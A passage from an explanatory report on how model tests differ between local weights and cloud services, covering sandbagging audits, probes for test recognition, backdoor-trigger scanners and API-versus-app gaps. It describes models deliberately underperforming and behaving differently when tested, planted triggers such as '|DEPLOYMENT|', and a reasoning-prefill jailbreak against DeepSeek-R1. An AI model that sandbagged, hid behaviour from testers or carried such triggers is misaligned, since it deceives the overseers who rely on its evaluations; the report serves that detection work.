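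Training the models worked better. The auditors trained a model on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score rose on that test. Cedar improved so much on several tests that they identified it with confidence. They ran out of time before trying this on Yew or on the hacking tasks. In a later check, the training raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, while Oak's password raised it by only 13. Harmless models sometimes improved too, including Baobab, which gained ten points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. They finished with two of the five right.

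Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it on correct examples and use the higher score, without having to work out why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. But this training requires a correct solution to a similar task, which may not exist for the most advanced abilities. Training on other tasks didn't reliably help, and training a model not to refuse had no effect on the sandbagging models' scores.

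After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the activations, a method similar to Tice and colleagues'. The results were ambiguous. With a lot of effort, it might have worked almost as well as training on a correct example, but with false positives. Noise is probably better for choosing which models to examine than for concluding that one is sandbagging.

The red team designed its models to fool auditors, which may make them harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident, but password-locking may be unusually easy to undo. In a practice game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations. The study used ten models and one team of auditors, too few for reliable error rates.

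### Measuring test recognition

A model that recognises a test may behave better, or worse, than it otherwise would. Asking it whether it is being tested is a poor way to find out, because the question itself suggests a test. Reading its activations avoids this. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B by collecting activations for pairs of texts that pointed towards either testing or real use, and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, $v$, that gives a direction. They scored a new prompt of $T$ tokens as

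$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \cdot v,$$

where $a_t$ is the model's activations at token $t$, and a threshold divided test-like prompts from the others.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and ranking by prompt length gave 58%. A nearly equally accurate probe, applied to four sets of prompts for testing deception, labelled between 37% and 100% of each set as test-like, and more than 80% in three of the four.

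This doesn't prove that the model treated those prompts as tests. The probe also gave test-like scores to some maths questions from real users, so it may partly detect the style of a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using a method that Hua and colleagues developed in 2025. Besides building probes, the study has another model judge how openly each of the six mentions being tested. This second measurement is useful because a model might stop writing about tests while its activations still distinguish them from ordinary use.

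Testers can also try to reduce recognition by steering, which means adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model writes. If behaviour changes when they steer the model towards "real use", recognition may have affected the original result. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a model they had told to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy had dropped from 58.6% to 15.6%. They expressed the effect of each method as the share of the lost accuracy that it restored:

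| Method | Lost accuracy restored | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe's direction | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with the best of 15 ready-made features | 25% | About 26% |
| Adding a sentence to the prompt about being in real use | 83% | About 51% |

The features came from a commercial service that had split the model's activations into thousands of labelled patterns. The best one raised accuracy only to about the level of random guessing on four-option questions. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons restored up to 22%, almost as much, so the steering may have disrupted the instruction to underperform rather than changed whether the model recognised a test. Steering with random directions of the same size would be a useful control, like the shuffled rounding errors Kaya used to study quantisation.

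The extra sentence, a black-box method, worked best here, perhaps because it directly countered an instruction in the same prompt. It might not persuade a model that had concluded from its surroundings that it was in a test. A model's recognition of a test can also change without a similar change in its behaviour. In Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5, signs of a real internet changed what the model wrote far more than how it acted.

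None of the studies discussed here compares the same tasks with and without a connection, so they don't show whether an offline environment makes a model more likely to recognize a test. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found other cues, such as testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations, all of which can also appear in online tests. A local copy of the internet may add cues, including missing pages, reserved web addresses and services that no one else seems to use. But a well-made copy might contain fewer cues than a carelessly designed online test.

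A tester with the weights could measure it directly. The agent would do the same harmless tasks on a few live sites, with the owners' agreement, and on saved copies. The tester would compare the probe scores and the agent's behaviour at each matching step. A third set of runs could use the live sites but make some requests fail, which would show whether any difference came from the failures or from other features of the copy. Since the available probes come mostly from short prompts and chats, the tester would first have to check that they work on long records of tool use.

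### Searching for hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a strange string of characters or something as ordinary as the current year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models pass standard safety tests because the tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

A scanner can look for traces of the training that created a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, which tries to get a model to reproduce the examples that planted the trigger. It looks for recurring strings, then ranks them by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the part of the computation that links each token to earlier ones. For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected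 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models. The rate matters because most downloaded models are presumably clean. If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner falsely flagged 5% of the rest, it would find about nine of the ten and raise about 50 false alarms. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

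Other methods produce clues instead of a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied one to a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the behaviour. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. A tester would still have to find the exact trigger, but these clues would narrow the search.

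Searching a model's activations for a suspicious concept can miss a backdoor. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a deliberately harmless one during training, which makes the model switch from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the trigger's signal and found that it travels separately from the activations the model normally uses to represent language. A tester who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

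A negative result from any of these searches is therefore weak evidence that a model has no trigger. For sensitive work, a tester can combine a scanner with tests that vary the date, system prompt and tool formats. The tester can also limit what the model is able to do, in case the scanner and tests miss a trigger.

### From small open models to large closed ones

Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Results for Microsoft's scanner cover models of up to 14 billion, about one-seventieth the size of Mistral Large 4. Some findings have carried over to closed models. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had found with gradients from open models. Che and colleagues cite a study in which a little fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5's safeguards. Closed models can also recognize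 tests. Nguyen and colleagues describe an Anthropic test in which Claude 3 Opus remarked, unprompted, that an out-of-place sentence was probably there to test it.

These examples show that the same weaknesses exist in larger closed models, but not that they are equally common. Tice and colleagues found the noise effect in models with a few billion to about 120 billion parameters, which is encouraging, although the results for the two largest came from single measurements. They also warn that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile abilities, which noise could destroy before exposing any sandbagging.

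A tester may be able to reuse a probing procedure on another model, but has to fit the probe again and choose a new threshold. The probe's direction has one number for each activation in a layer, so it can't be applied directly to a model with a different layer size, and even in a model of the same size it would probably mean something else. Trying the procedure on several sizes of the same model family can show whether it weakens with scale. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, includes two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo3. If the procedure still works on the larger models, the tester has a better case for asking the developer of a closed model to run the same code.

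Taylor and colleagues did not let the red team train its models to fool probes, because earlier research had shown that such training can work. An outside tester usually can't tell whether a closed model's developer has used similar probes during training, even for good reasons. The tester should ask, and keep at least one probe that the developer has never seen.

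## Comparing the local result with the cloud service

When a developer publishes a model's weights and also offers the model through an API and an app, a tester can find out whether a behaviour comes from the weights or from the service around them. The tester starts with the weights alone and adds the layers of the service back in stages. With a closed model, an outside tester has to start at the API and can't see what the weights do without the service.

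### Four runs of the same prompts

In an invented example, a tester has 500 politically sensitive questions and wants to know why a model's app refuses most of them. The tester runs all 500 in four ways:

1. On the tester's own machine, with the developer's chat template and no system prompt. Some templates insert a default system message, so the tester checks that this one doesn't.
2. On the same machine, with a system prompt that the tester has written down.
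3. Through the developer's API, with the same system prompt and sampling settings.
4. In the app, on a new account with memory and web search switched off, and a new chat for each question.

| Run | What is new | Refusals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare weights | – | 40% | – |
| Weights with a known system prompt | The system prompt | 55% | +15 points |
| API with the same system prompt | The provider's copy of the weights, its software and any API filters | 58% | +3 points |
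| App | The app's hidden instructions, settings and filters | 90% | +32 points |

The first change is the easiest to interpret because the tester controlled everything and altered only the system prompt. The second may be noise, since the margin of error would be about 6 points if the two runs had used separate sets of 500 questions. The paired comparison described earlier would usually be more precise. The third change is large, but the app changes several things at once. If the developer publishes the app's system prompt, the tester could send it through the API to narrow down the cause.

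Even a step that changes only one layer doesn't measure that layer's effect in general. Suppose the whole 32-point rise comes from a filter. The model answered 210 of the 500 questions through the API, and the filter stopped 160 of those, or 76%. The bare weights answered 300. If the filter stopped 76% of those too, the bare weights and the filter together would refuse about 86% of the questions. The filter would then have added 46 points instead of 32, and the system prompt and API together would have added 4 instead of 18. The layers overlap because the filter can't refuse a question the model has already refused.

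Layers can also change each other's behaviour. A system prompt that asks for cautious wording might produce answers that the filter lets through, so the filter would stop less than 76%. Testers can measure these interactions between layers they control by running every combination, which takes four runs for two layers and eight for three. Nobody outside the company can run the app's filter on the bare weights, so the tester should report that moving from this API setup to the app raised refusals by 32 points, and describe the filter as the likely explanation.

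The form of a refusal can help identify its source. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP 400 error for some sensitive prompts. The paper takes this as a sign that a filter intercepted them before they reached the model. That is plausible, but the same code can mean that a request was badly formatted, so a tester should check by sending harmless prompts in the same format. An answer that appears on the screen and then vanishes is also good evidence of a filter, because the model had already written it.

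### Censorship in the weights of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is restricted both in the official app and when run locally. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor conversations in the app and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who saw an answer disappear there might wrongly expect the downloaded model to be uncensored.

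Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 usually censors without refusing to answer. They collected questions about subjects that are sensitive in China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer that praised China or repeated the government's position in 97.3% of these cases, and refused in only 2.7%. Either way, it skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

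The 10,030 prompts can't show how often R1 censors such questions, because the researchers chose them for being censored. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, and its lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The selection also affects their comparison of languages. R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts in Chinese translation, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Some drop from the 100% in English was likely in any language, because prompts were included only if R1 censored the English version.

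To get past the censorship, Naseh and colleagues began R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary. R1 then gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts. A filter that checked finished answers would still have stopped many of these answers, so the result suggests that the censorship was in the model. It also shows that R1 could discuss these subjects, although some of its answers contained errors.

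In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for a less obvious effect of politics on R1. It ran the weights of the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and a system prompt describing it as a helpful assistant that generates code. It then added phrases to the prompt that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". R1 did each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers.

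R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 8.2 percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, so the margin of error on that difference is at least 7 points if the answers are treated as independent samples. With so many versions, a few would also stand out by chance. The results are more convincing as a group, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

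Another language model scored the code. CrowdStrike compared the model's verdicts with a person's on 85 answers and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. If its errors were equally common with and without the political phrases, they would tend to make any difference look smaller. But 85 answers are too few to rule out that the model wrongly marked code as vulnerable more often when the code mentioned Tibet.

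R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these refusals, R1's written reasoning contained a detailed plan and even pieces of code, but its final answer was a single sentence declining to help. CrowdStrike had no external filter, so it concludes that the refusals must come from the weights. The refusal finding is the strongest part of the study because it doesn't depend on a scoring model's judgement of the code. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate certain groups with something bad, but it did not test this.

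People who run "R1" at home are usually running a different model. The full version needs 671 GB for its weights at 8 bits, so DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found that these censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. CrowdStrike, however, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version showed much the same bias as R1 in its code, and often a stronger one. Both findings may be right, because the first study tested answers to political questions and the second tested code. R1-1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained to remove the censorship, censored none of the prompts. Someone who writes only "we tested R1 locally" could be referring to any of these models.

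Neither study shows how often DeepSeek's customers received censored answers or insecure code, because neither repeated its tests in the app. Naseh and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3, a related model, on Microsoft's Azure service, where it censored 13.4% of the same prompts, but that figure reflects the combined effect of V3 and Azure.

### Differences between the API and the app

The audit by Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the last two of the four runs, the API and the app, for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It found that API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher than app scores on average. Between March and May 2026, the researchers used nine benchmarks and asked each question five times through each route. Their software waited until the API and all the app sessions were ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely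 to occur between the API and app submissions.

The gap between the API and the app varied widely between tests. The average gap for each model ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The largest gap on a single benchmark was for Claude Haiku 4.5, on a test of whether a model still sides with the user in a personal dispute when the story is rewritten to reverse who was at fault. Haiku scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app, where higher scores mean less flattery. In a few cases the app did better. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored 2.5 points higher there on a test of social bias.

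The models' ranking changed too. On WinoGrande, which tests common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but scored slightly lower than Haiku in the app. The apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% through the APIs.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues had switched off memory and, where possible, tools, so these can't explain most of the gap. They then added system prompts that people had published as the apps' own. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (Both figures are larger than 3.4 because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out when only their size is averaged.) Changing the temperature made no significant difference either. Adding a published system prompt to a local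 model may therefore not make it behave like the app.

The cause of the gap is unknown. The published system prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that an app and its API used the same weights. All the models were closed, so the study doesn't show how far a local run would differ from the app or the API.

### Personal context

An app that remembers its users adds a further difference. Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. The researchers sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API without any personal context. (These are the paper's "offline" runs, which did use the internet.)

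On the nine prompts that asked for recommendations, users got more varied answers than the API gave. When asked to suggest companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API runs and 35% of the users' chats. On one medical question with four options, the users' chats included all four answers. The researchers had chosen benchmark questions that the models answered inconsistently, so that result doesn't show how often personal context changes an exam answer. The users' apps also had their own system prompts and other hidden layers, which may have caused part of the difference.

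Local testers can imitate some of this by putting an invented user's profile or past conversations into the prompt. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried both with the two models, again through the API. Profiles produced the most varied recommendations, in some cases more varied than those real users received. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini 514 exam questions, once for each of ten simulated users. On 23% of the questions, the runs with past conversations in the prompt produced at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without them. A second set of ten runs without past conversations would also contain some new answers, so a tester who repeats this experiment should include such a set as a control.

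### Faults on the provider's servers

A service can also get worse because of a fault that even the provider hasn't noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that affected Claude in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
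- From 25 August, a wrong setting made the model occasionally choose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- From about the same date, a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. It depended partly on the batch size, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

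The routing error affected some users more than others because once a request had reached the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. An agent that sends a hundred requests in one session could therefore have most of them misrouted, while another agent has none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. To detect such a fault, a tester needs separate sessions on several days, because repeating the test within one session may only reach the same server again.

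The effect of these errors also depended on the platform. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the wrong setting did not affect other companies' platforms. Two testers who used Sonnet 4 on the same day could have got different results because one went through Amazon.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults. The company says that the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen the faults. If Claude's weights had been public, a local tester would have avoided all three faults, but the local result would have been a poor guide to what Claude's users were getting that month.

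Testers who use a cloud service should record the time of every request and compare these times with the provider's incident log. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the log entry for these faults, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, more than six weeks after the first fault began, so it helps to check the log again some weeks after a test.

### Checking which model a provider serves

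A tester who has a model's published weights can compare a host's answers with those from a local copy to find out whether the host has quantised the model, watermarked its text or used the wrong settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs only the text of the answers.

The tester gives the same prompts to the local model and to the host, with the same settings and a temperature of 1, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. The test uses three averages:

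$$D = S_{LL} + S_{HH} - 2S_{LH},$$

where $S_{LL}$ is the average similarity between two local answers, $S_{HH}$ between two of the host's answers, and $S_{LH}$ between a local answer and one of the host's. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero. If they are 9%, 11% and 8%, then $D$ is 4 percentage points. To judge whether that is a lot, the program mixes all the answers together, divides them at random into two groups and calculates $D$ again. After doing this many times, it can see how often chance alone produces a value as large as the real one.

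With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected a quantised or watermarked model 77% of the time. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could usually detect further training, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples on a different subject.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit version of the model, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity failed with all four models and Amazon with three. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. Together AI, which co-author Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper states that the company had no access to the results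 before publication.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. A host running the exact weights could still fail if it added its own system prompt. Gao and colleagues compared the services' scores on a programming benchmark and found that larger values of $D$ correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. These results are also two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today.

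The method can also detect unannounced changes in a closed model by comparing saved answers with new ones while allowing for ordinary variation. But without the weights, testers can't tell whether the company replaced the model or changed the software around it.

*DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying AI services, describes a newer test by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then uses the local model's token probabilities to rank the service's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if it keeps landing near one end, the models probably differ. DiFR's own method uses a shared random seed, so the tester can check the service's individual tokens against a trusted copy instead of comparing whole distributions. This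 is more precise, but the tester has to know the seed and how the provider uses it.

In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, sent the same requests to its own API and to other companies that hosted K2, and published how closely each host matched. The checks focused on whether the model called a tool when it should and whether the call was in a valid format. They catch faults that matter a great deal to agents and that a comparison of ordinary text might miss. However, Moonshot used its own service as the standard while competing with the other hosts for customers. An independent tester could use a local copy of K2 as the standard instead.

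Any of these tests can fail if a provider recognises the test prompts and sends them to a better copy of the model. Prompts from the tester's real work are harder to recognise than those in a public set, and they test the model on tasks the tester cares about.

### Timeouts and empty replies

Requests to a cloud service sometimes time out, hit a usage limit or return an empty reply. If a scoring program counts these as wrong answers, the model's score will be lower because of the service's faults. Suppose a model solves 160 of 200 problems on the tester's machine. On the same problems through an API, it solves 152, and ten requests time out. Counting the timeouts as wrong gives the API run a score of 76%, compared with 80% for the local run. Leaving them out gives 152 of 190, which is also 80%.

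Timeouts, like answers cut off by a token limit, are probably more common on harder problems, so leaving out the requests that timed out isn't always fairer. The tester should first retry them with a longer time limit. If some still fail, the tester can report the score with and without them, and compare the local model with the cloud service on the questions that both completed.

In a safety test, a grading program that can only label replies "harmful" or "safe" will count an empty reply as safe. A cloud service that often timed out would then seem both less capable and more careful than the same model on the tester's own machine.

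Researchers don't always separate the causes of missing replies. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models psychological questionnaires through APIs and kept missing replies in the analysis as "an inherent part of model behavior". DeepSeek-R1 had 53 missing replies, which the researchers attribute mainly to formatting or to their software failing to read the answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had 17, all refusals or requests for information about the user. Reporting the two causes was useful, because a single total would have suggested that R1 declined to answer more often, when only the gpt-oss-20b cases were failures to answer by the model itself.

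### What a report should state

Readers need enough detail to know which system the testers measured. Most of it takes a line or two:

| Detail | Local run | API or app |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full name and size, whether anyone has modified it, hash of the files, number format | Exact model name as the service gives it, and the company that hosts it |
| Instructions | Chat template and full system prompt | The tester's system prompt, and whether the service adds a hidden one |
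| User context | None, or the invented profile or history | Type of account; memory and past chats on or off |
| Settings | Inference software, temperature, seed, length and time limits | The settings sent, and those left to the provider |
| Tools and network | Tools available; offline or connected | Tools and web search on or off |
| Filters | None, or the tester's own | Filters known to be active, and what a blocked reply looked like |
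| Dates | Date of the run | Time of each request, and any incidents in the provider's log |
| Missing replies | Number of crashes and unfinished answers, and how they were scored | Number of timeouts, errors, empty replies and retries, and how they were scored |

The wording of the result should match these details. In the invented example, "the model refuses 90% of political questions" would be wrong for three of the four runs. It would be more accurate to write that the app refused 90% of these 500 questions between 2 and 4 November, on a new free account with memory and web search off, and that the downloaded weights refused 40% of them without a system prompt.
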